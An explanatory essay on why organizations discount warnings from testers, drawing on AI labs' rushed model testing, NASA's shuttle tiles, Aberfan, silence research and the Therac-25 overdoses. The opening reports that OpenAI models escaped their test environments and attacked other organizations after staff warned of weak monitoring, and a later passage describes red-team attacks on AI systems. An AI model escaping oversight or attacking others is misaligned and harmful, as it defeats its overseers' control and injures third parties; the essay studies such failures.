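# Why institutions discount warnings from their own testers and skeptics

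## How a warning reaches a release decision

Organizations that build risky things, such as spacecraft, medical devices and AI models, employ people to find faults in them, and sometimes proceed over those people's objections. In a recent case, two employees at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The executives had heard the warning and given a reason for going ahead, although the headline of the Straits Times story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), uses the word "ignored". We can't tell from the order of events whether closer monitoring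 would have stopped the attacks.

A warning is a claim, by someone inside an organization or working for it, that its product or plan may cause serious harm. Builders are the people whose work and standing depend on the product going out, such as the researchers who trained a model and the managers who promised a date. Testers are employees or contractors whose job is to find faults in the product. Skeptics doubt the product or plan on their own initiative. A builder who loses faith in a model becomes a skeptic, often a well-informed one, but the change can damage their standing. Testers normally have someone to report to, while skeptics have to find somebody willing to listen.

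### The checks before a release

At an AI lab, warnings matter most when they bear on the decision to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. A series of checks comes before that decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, lists its checks as of May 2025.

Staff run automated evaluations, which score the model on test questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts talk to the model to get a sense of how it behaves. Safety evaluations measure, among other things, how far the model will help a malicious user and how it answers questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks whether a release could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it brings in red teams, groups told to attack or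 misuse a system to find its faults. The company then gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at how they rate and use it. Someone with the authority to approve the release reviews all these results and approves it.

The results include scores, experts' impressions, records of successful attacks, and the share of users who pressed thumbs-up. No formula converts these into a common unit, so the person who signs off on the release has to decide how much weight to give an expert's impression relative to a score.

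### The stages a warning must survive

Before a warning can change a release decision, somebody must find the fault and report it. Somebody else must investigate the report, judge how serious the danger is, weigh it against the other evidence and the disadvantages of waiting, and act. The warning can fail at any of these points. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell asks about the middle steps: who receives the signal, who can keep it from going further, and whether and how soon it reaches the decision maker. Timing matters because the decision maker's remaining options depend on how far the system has already deteriorated (Lakats and Paté-Cornell, 2004, *Organizational warning systems*).

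Paté-Cornell had seen this happen to a warning of her own. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA funded a study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return to Earth. She and her student Paul Fischbeck examined the records of the first 33 flights. They found that insulating foam was coming off the external fuel tank and hitting the tiles, and that technicians had bonded some tiles badly. In their December 1990 report, they estimated that the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure was about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk.

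NASA acted on part of the report. It raised the technicians' pay, which had been so low that experienced workers were leaving for other jobs, and staff at Kennedy Space Center used the report's map of critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. But managers at Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the study did not justify changing them. NASA also asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The original study had counted weakly bonded tiles, but the contractor counted tiles that had fallen off in flight, and there had been one in 68 flights. The computed risk dropped to 1 in 3,000, then rose back to about 1 in 1,000 after two more tiles came off. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry with a damaged heat shield. The next day NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

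This is her account of her own work, and she notes that the debris seems to have struck the reinforced carbon on the edge of Columbia's left wing, which her study mostly had not examined. Even so, saying "NASA ignored the warning" would explain little, because one center acted on it, another heard it and rejected it, a recount made the danger look smaller, and the document eventually went missing.

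Better reporting channels help when a warning never reaches a decision maker, but not when a decision maker hears the warning and decides to proceed anyway. This second case, called an override, needs a different remedy, though an override is not always a mistake.

### When a warning justifies delay

Let *p* be the probability of a harm that delay would avert, *L* the loss if that harm occurs, and *C* the loss caused by delay. Delay is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Because *p* covers only harm that delay would avert, a dangerous model doesn't by itself justify delay. If the builders would spend an extra month without finding the fault and then release the model anyway, the delay averts nothing.

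A hypothetical lab is considering 1,000 releases, 5% of which are faulty. Its testers flag 80% of the faulty releases and mistakenly flag 10% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged releases, or about 30%, are faulty, even though the testers are good at their job. Sound releases outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, so a modest error rate on sound releases produces more false alarms than a high detection rate on faulty ones produces correct flags.

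Delaying every flagged release still saves money if a delay costs less than 30% of the loss from a faulty release. Suppose a faulty release costs $100 million and a delay costs $5 million. Delaying all 135 flagged releases then costs $675 million and prevents $4 billion in losses. If each delay costs $40 million, the total rises to $5.4 billion, and the lab would do better to override its testers. These figures hold only if every faulty release does its full damage and every delay fixes the fault. If delays fix only half the faults, the break-even point falls from 30% of the loss to 15%.

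The chance that a flagged release is faulty depends heavily on the 5% base rate. If only 1% of releases are faulty, the same testers raise 8 true flags and 99 false ones, and a flagged release has a 7.5% chance of being faulty. Builders and testers can therefore agree on how accurate the testing is and still disagree about a particular flag, because they start from different beliefs about how often releases are faulty. For a new kind of model, nobody has a long enough record to establish that rate. Builders and testers may also disagree about *L*, which no record could settle. Paté-Cornell holds that trading false alarms against missed dangers requires a value judgment.

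People find it hard to tolerate frequent false alarms, even when doing so saves money. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a paper on weather warnings, works through the fable with contemporary prices. When six villagers run to the hillside, each loses an hour of work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, for a total of $600. Responding costs a tenth as much as losing the sheep, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one, and up to nine in ten cries could be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

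Roulston and Smith then assume that the share of people who respond to a warning falls as false alarms rise. In the simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. The best threshold for a cheap precaution then rises from near zero to 1/√3, or about 58%, which is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service was using for its early warnings of severe weather. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) had already included people's memory of past alerts in the design of a warning system.

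By this reasoning, a tester might sensibly keep quiet about a 20% danger in order to be believed about a 70% one. That conclusion is unattractive when the 20% danger is a catastrophe, and it rests on an assumed relation between false alarms and people's response to warnings that Roulston and Smith themselves call poorly understood. They prefer that the forecaster give the probability and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. A tester at a lab would then write "about a 30% chance of a serious fault" instead of "unsafe". A decision maker who has read "30%" ten times has less reason to feel deceived when seven of the ten releases turn out sound.

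### Why accident histories mislead

Much of what outsiders know about overridden warnings comes from inquiries, which begin only after an accident. Suppose the made-up lab overrides every flag. Fifty faulty releases do harm, each leads to an inquiry, and in forty cases the investigators find that testers had given a warning. Someone who reads all fifty reports will correctly learn that warnings preceded four in five of the disasters, but may well also conclude that the testers are nearly always right. They were right in only 40 cases out of 135, and the reports don't include the 95 false alarms. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on another disaster researcher, complained that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not.

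The record also omits warnings that worked. Paté-Cornell's students studied an airline's maintenance data and found that rare errors had let the flaps and slats on the front edge of a wing drop on one side during flight. This had never happened at a critical moment, so there had been no accident. The airline changed its procedure. A heeded warning like this can look just like a false alarm afterwards, because nobody can point to the crash it prevented. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck were finalists for a prize for the tile study in 1994, and the jury told them they had lost because they could not prove that their recommendations would save NASA money.

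Accident histories are therefore good evidence of how a warning can get lost, but not of how often warnings are right. People making a release decision need to know how often they are right, and have to act before the outcome is known. In November 2026, Madison Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* drew on more than two dozen sources to report such fears inside the two labs. The outcome in those cases is not yet known.

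Knowing the outcome also distorts the evidence, because it shows which signals mattered. The classic study is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines why the United States was unprepared for the Japanese attack in 1941 despite having so many indications of it. American intelligence had signs that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, it also had signs pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier indications of an imminent attack had come to nothing, which made the country less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter called the mass of irrelevant and conflicting material "noise". Analysts at the time could not pick the true signals out of it, which is easy to do now that the outcome is known.

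A low probability was not a sufficient reason to do nothing. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modeled the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor as a decision problem, in which an analyst updates the odds with each new signal and chooses between raising an alert and waiting for more. The probabilities of the various attacks stayed fairly low in their model, but the consequences were so large that the calculation could still have been useful to commanders. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, but analysts at the time misread it. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose their signals knowing the outcome, so their model is not a fair test of what an analyst could have done in 1941. They also assume that the analyst and the commander want the same things, which fits poorly where one person's job is to find faults and another's is to release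 the product.

Wohlstetter's analysts struggled with signals that arrived over weeks and months. The British sociologist Barry Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied dangers that built up over years. He read the public inquiries into three disasters and found a common sequence. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During what Turner called an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or grasps what they mean. A triggering event exposes them, the disaster follows, and after the rescue the organization revises its beliefs. Turner reserved the idea of incubation for events that people missed or misread. If people had recognized a warning and only their response was at fault, he was inclined to call the result an accident rather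 than a disaster.

The causes common to his cases included rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem that drew attention away from a bigger one, a tendency to play down danger as it emerged, and neglect of outsiders' complaints. One of the three disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Residents had complained to the local council about black, greasy floodwater, and in 1963 and 1964 the council wrote to the National Coal Board, which owned the tip, about the danger from coal slurry. According to doc.surf's *aberfan disaster*, the tip had moved twice in 1963. The Board said the larger movement was a "tailings run", a run-off from the surface that left the tip stable, rather than a slide. It stopped putting the finest waste there but went on tipping the rest.

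The letters reached the right organization, but the Board's own description of the hazard prevailed over the residents'. Turner later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that powerful organizations can specify which hazards they recognize. Inquiries into three disasters cannot show how many complaints about other tips were groundless, and the Coal Board presumably received some that were. But the pattern has recurred at an AI lab. The Straits Times reported that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI and that the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on reported problems.

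## Getting faults found and reported

Testers can report only the faults they have the time and access to find, and many testers start when the product is nearly finished. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. The interviewees included red teamers at technology companies, contractors, engineers who tested alongside their main job, a product manager and several university researchers. Eleven described testing that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing that started just before public release.

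At that stage a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed deadline. One contractor remembered that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win because that would save a lot of trouble later. Another contractor's team broke into a weather-prediction system, paused its sensors and generated fake disaster reports. Managers first thought the fakes might make good social media promotion. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the attack had exposed a flaw in the system's architecture that the defenders could not fix.

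Ren and colleagues call this reaction organizational resistance. They also found companies that tested only as far as regulators required, which they call "mediocracy". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Such a test can't find a harm that isn't on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, which would be enough to avoid regulators' attention. Ren and colleagues also describe inertia, which came from testers working too closely with developers. One researcher said that testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for bugs along the same lines as its developers, so they tried attacks the model was already defended against instead of finding ways around its defenses.

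Testers' access to models varied too. One researcher used an optimization algorithm to search for prompts that would break a model when he could see inside it, but when he could only send it questions, he had to use methods that work from its answers alone. Red teams were also small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

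The study interviewed seventeen people recruited through social networks and referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience of the work, so it can't show how common any of this is. It also gives only the testers' side of the disputes. But the interviews make it easy to see why late testing and resistance go together, since the later a fault is found, the more the builders have to lose by admitting it.

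### A week for GPT-4o

When OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, it had recently adopted a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The model was its first big chance to apply the framework. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, the company's leaders set the launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then squeezed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week, despite employees' complaints. The employees expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

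OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model extensively and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. An anonymous member of the testing team said a week had been long enough to complete the tests but conceded that it was not the best way to do them. The team had prepared for weeks with dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

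The fallback plan probably mattered more than the party invitations. If the results were bad, OpenAI could launch a slightly older model instead of cancelling the launch, which made it much easier to act on them. The plan's weakness was that it would be used only if a hurried week of testing turned up something alarming. The team even had to warn the advisers who review the results that they would have little time to analyze them.

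Testing an earlier version of a model can sometimes stand in for testing the final one, provided the safety margin is large. Suppose a lab's rules require extra safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If an earlier version completes 15%, and the remaining stages of training have never added more than 10 percentage points, the lab can be fairly confident about the final model without testing it. It can't if the earlier version completes 42%, because a 10-point gain would take the final model past the threshold. The margin also has to cover the last stage of training, which shapes how the model follows instructions and may bring out abilities the earlier version did not show. This argument fits Anthropic's safety framework, which relied on such a margin between rounds of testing, better than OpenAI's, which appeared to commit OpenAI to testing the models it would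 actually release.

Testing did not get longer afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called the change "reckless". Calendar time is a rough measure, because automated tests can do in hours what would take people weeks. But the Financial Times's sources also described less thorough testing with fewer resources, and 11 of the 15 testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they could get. The evidence for 2026 points to haste but does not include how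 many days testers had. One example is the answer that OpenAI's executives gave the two employees who had complained about monitoring.

### Why bad news stalls

Once testers find a fault, somebody has to tell people who would rather not hear about it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's 1970 experiment. Each of 36 subjects was working on a dummy task when an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for either good news or bad news. After the experimenters left, an actor playing the absent participant arrived. All but one of the subjects mentioned the message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82%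 also said so, but only 26% of those who had heard it was bad did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

Tesser, Rosen and a colleague then tested whether people avoid giving bad news to anyone or only to the person it concerns. Each subject sat in a waiting room with two actors. After the actors stepped out, an experimenter left news for one of them. When the other actor came back first, 85% of subjects said that a call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned came back, every subject relayed good news but only half relayed bad news. The equivalent at a lab would be testers discussing a fault freely among themselves but keeping quiet about it with the manager whose launch depends on it.

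Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Most earlier experiments suggested that messengers are protecting their own image, but Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, points out that most of those experiments used strangers. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it. Across 309 responses, reluctance to tell averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed. If the same holds among longtime colleagues, some testers soften their reports out of kindness, and protecting them from dismissal would not change that.

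Unlike testers, none of these subjects had a duty to deliver the message. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students mostly chose to deliver bad news face to face, though the researchers had expected them to avoid this by sending memos. They suggest that the managerial role and the explicit instruction were the reason. So the 26% figure shows how strong the reluctance can be when nobody is responsible for the message, not what share of bad test results get through.

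Inside a company, the person who receives a warning usually has power over the person who gives it. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries, recruited through part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about a concern they thought important, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The subjects they most often kept quiet about were the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and problems with how the organization worked (35%), and a warning about a product can easily sound like a complaint about both.

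In the study, 85% of the volunteers had kept quiet about a concern at least once. When asked why, 30% mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% mentioned damage to relationships they depended on, and a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fewer mentioned fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%), or not wanting to hurt somebody else (20%). Nearly a third pointed to their own inexperience or low rank, which is worrying because many red teams consist of interns and recent graduates. The study didn't measure what share of concerns went unreported, and the volunteers knew that it was about speaking up.

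Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken had already named this collective withholding in *Organizational silence* (2000). They trace it largely to managers. Their article *Sounds of Silence* argues that top managers fear negative feedback, especially from below, and tend to believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers ask for little feedback and dismiss what they get. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, sometimes on little evidence. If someone who objected later misses a promotion, for example, colleagues may assume that the objection was the reason. Managers can mistake the employees' silence for consensus.

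The interviews are consistent with this theory but don't test it well. A laboratory experiment and two employee surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, give stronger support for one part of it. Across the three studies, people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent. The effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. Although a lab can't make every tester powerful, it can have them report to supervisors who are open to input.

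### When the listener carries on

A warning that reaches the right person may still change nothing. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who study information systems, interviewed auditors of troubled software projects and heard repeatedly that managers had received the auditors' reports and continued anyway. They called this the deaf effect. The name is a little misleading, since it also covers managers who hear a warning and override it.

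In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to act as a project leader who had received a report of serious problems with a system. Management wanted the system in use, and the students had to decide whether to launch it or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Students were more willing to hold the system when they judged the report relevant, and they were more likely to judge it relevant when the reporter was credible, when reporting was the reporter's job and when they thought the risk was high. An earlier experiment by Cuellar, Keil and another colleague had also found that people judged a report more relevant when the auditor was credible, which made them more willing to stop.

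Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, also found that people ignore bad news from someone who lacks credibility or has no assigned role in reporting it. Men in their study perceived less risk than women did and were more likely to ignore the news. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that listeners are more likely to ignore bad news when they have an illusion of control over the project or see their surroundings as highly political. The finding about assigned roles helps explain why skeptics have a harder time than testers. A skeptic may be just as well informed, but the listener can question why this person is raising the matter.

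Whether people heed a warning also depends on their relationship with the person giving it. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, found that managers were more likely to heed an auditor they saw as a partner. A later paper, *Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors stop runaway information systems*, tested this on 88 American managers and also varied the message. All the managers read that an internal auditor had found serious problems with a project and advised them to redirect it. Some also read that most of their peers in the company would redirect it in these circumstances. Separately, the auditor was described as either a trusted partner or an opponent with a history of embarrassing project owners.

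Both changes made managers more inclined to think that their peers would stop, and managers who thought so were less willing to continue. But the relationship with the auditor had a much larger effect. On the paper's standardized scale, the sentence about peers lowered willingness to continue by about 0.07 through beliefs about peers (0.281 × 0.243). Seeing the auditor as a partner lowered it by the same amount through those beliefs and by another 0.24 directly, for a total of about 0.31. A repeat with 170 students produced the same pattern.

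Labs should apply these findings cautiously. The opponent in the scenario was someone "not to be trusted", so the experiment didn't separate the effect of independence from that of distrust, and we don't learn how managers respond to a tester who is both independent and trusted. Becoming the builders' partner could also make testers less imaginative, as Ren and colleagues' interviewees described. And an appeal to peers can backfire. The e-commerce engineer's company looked at its competitors and concluded that being almost the worst was acceptable.

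Almost all of these experiments used made-up projects, and many used students, so no one's bonus or safety was at stake. They are decent evidence about which features make people pay attention to a messenger, but weak evidence about how much attention a tester would get two days before a launch.

### What a lab can choose

A lab can decide when testing starts, and Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, because early findings arrive before the builders have put so much work into a design. That is a sensible inference from their interviews, although they did not compare companies that test early with those that test late. Early testing can't replace a check on the final model unless the safety margin is wide, but it gives the lab tested versions to fall back on, as OpenAI had in 2024. It also lets testers spend the last week looking for what has changed instead of starting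 from nothing.

Someone also has to decide how long testing lasts. When leaders fix a launch date first, testers get whatever time is left, and every delay in development shortens it. If testers decide, testing tends to run too long, since they don't bear the cost of waiting and can always think of one more test. The earlier rule for delay gives a rough guide. If another week costs $5 million and the fault in question would cost $100 million, the week is worth it only if it raises the chance of averting the harm by more than 5 percentage points. For many ordinary faults it won't. For a catastrophe costing $100 billion, which is below the range in OpenAI's definition, an improvement of 1 in 20,000 is enough. A short deadline may therefore be reasonable for checking a chatbot's tone but unreasonable for checking whether it can help someone build a weapon. It would also be better to agree on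 a list of tests to finish than on a number of days, before anyone sends out invitations.

The last choice is whether testers' reports reach the decision maker unedited. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when passing it to their superiors. Each extra level of management is another opportunity to do this, as NASA's levels were before the Challenger launch. Putting bad news in writing helps. *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (INFORMS, 1999) describes an experiment with 117 Boston University students, who cushioned bad news less when they sent it by computer.

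Editing can help because an executive may not have the time to read raw results or the background to understand them. A good summary can make a report's relevance clear, and the deaf-effect experiments suggest that this is what moves people. But the builders have an interest in how the summary reads. The testers could write it themselves and send it directly to the decision-maker, along with the full results and a separate reply from the builders.

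## Investigating a reported fault: the Therac-25

A warning can also fail because the people who investigate it wrongly conclude there is no fault. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, the Canadian state corporation Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused them. The hospitals were AECL's customers rather than its testers, but they saw the harm first. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by the computer scientists Leveson and Turner, who pieced it together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

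### The machine

The Therac-25 could treat tumors with two kinds of beam. For shallow tissue it used electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue it fired the electrons at a target to make X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current as electron treatment. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which rotated the right pieces into the beam's path. A third turntable position held only a mirror, which let the operator aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. The great danger was that the strong current might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

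The earlier Therac-20 had circuits and mechanical devices, called interlocks, that kept the beam off when something was out of position. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a single programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the program for an even older machine, and left very little documentation.

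### Six overdoses

On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. Still later estimated that she had received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. She sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate.

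The second overdose came on July 26 in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as was standard practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. She did this four times. An AECL technician later put the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL sent an engineer but couldn't reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part and told hospitals they could return to normal operation. Its earlier letter asking American hospitals to check the turntable by eye had not mentioned an injury. Canadian regulators also wanted a full shutdown after any dose-rate fault and an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL let operators press "proceed" only three times instead of five and did not install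 the device.

In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL on January 31, 1986. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and gave two pages of technical reasons. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

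On March 21 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The display also indicated that the machine had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "proceed". The patient, who felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, was getting up to find help when the second shot hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

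Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that AECL staff told him they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7.

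Four days later the same operator made the same typing mistake and corrected it the same way. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and this patient died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much practice they could produce the malfunction at will, and they found that it depended on how fast they typed. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce it, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

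Once the operator had entered the type of beam, the software took about eight seconds to set a group of magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time, but a programming error made it stop after the first of several short delays. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed "electron" and another part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The beam's strong current then overwhelmed the dose detectors, so the display showed far too low a dose. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

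AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. It was still working on a permanent fix when the sixth overdose occurred, in Yakima on January 17, 1987. The operator had used the mirror position to line up the patient, and the beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died in April. AECL's engineers could not reproduce this overdose either, but after a week of checking the hardware they turned to the software and found a different error.

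While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran the same setup test hundreds of times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied one byte, which can only hold 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the "set" command just as this happened. AECL corrected the error by giving the counter a fixed nonzero value.

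### Why AECL didn't believe the reports

AECL's engineers looked for faults after Hamilton and Tyler, and failing to find one reassured them more than it should have. If an engineer had tried to reproduce the counter error by pressing "set" at random moments, one press in 256 would have come when the counter was at zero, so 50 presses would have had only an 18% chance of exposing the error. An engineer who initially put the chance of such an error at 50% should still have put it at about 45% after 50 clean trials. The Tyler fault appeared only when the operator typed quickly, so someone typing slowly could have repeated the test for a year without seeing it.

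In 1983 the company had also drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it and estimates their probabilities. It estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy and a 4 in a billion chance that it would select the wrong mode, but its report justified neither figure. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. The estimates therefore seem to have covered only failures of the computer's hardware, although safety now depended mostly on the software.

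AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of hours) gives 95% confidence only that dangerous failures occur less than once in 900 hours. AECL mistook the software's reliability for safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, as Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*.

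After changing the switch, AECL told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Yet AECL conceded in its final incident report that it could "only suspect" the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the switch's failure rate with those of the other interlocks. That might be a fair estimate of the danger from a faulty switch, but it left out software errors. A physicist at Yakima later wrote that the staff had not believed an overdose had occurred in 1985, partly because AECL had claimed such a large improvement.

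Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that in every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. She prefers the rule in the US Navy's submarine safety program, which admits only evidence that someone can verify and so excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the program began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the program covered. But the program also made other changes, so we can't tell from this record how much the evidence rule helped. Leveson's sample also includes only accidents, so it omits the calculations that were right. A calculated probability can also be a warning, as Paté-Cornell's estimate for the shuttle tiles was. AECL's figures were bad because they left out the part of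 the machine that nobody had analyzed.

The last reason for disbelief was that no one else had complained, which was false. When AECL told the Yakima hospital in February 1986 that it knew of no similar injuries, it had already investigated the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had filed her lawsuit. FDA investigators found that the company had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the person who wrote the letter may not have known about these cases. But the hospitals relied on the answer, because a single strange burn was weak evidence of a fault in the machine.

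Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eleven hospitals with a Therac-25 would see an unexplained burn from some other cause once in ten years. Together they would be expected to see about one in the ten months from June 1985 to March 1986. There were four, and at the assumed rate that would happen by chance only a little over 1% of the time. Only AECL could have made this calculation, and it did not collect the cases.

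### What changed the outcome

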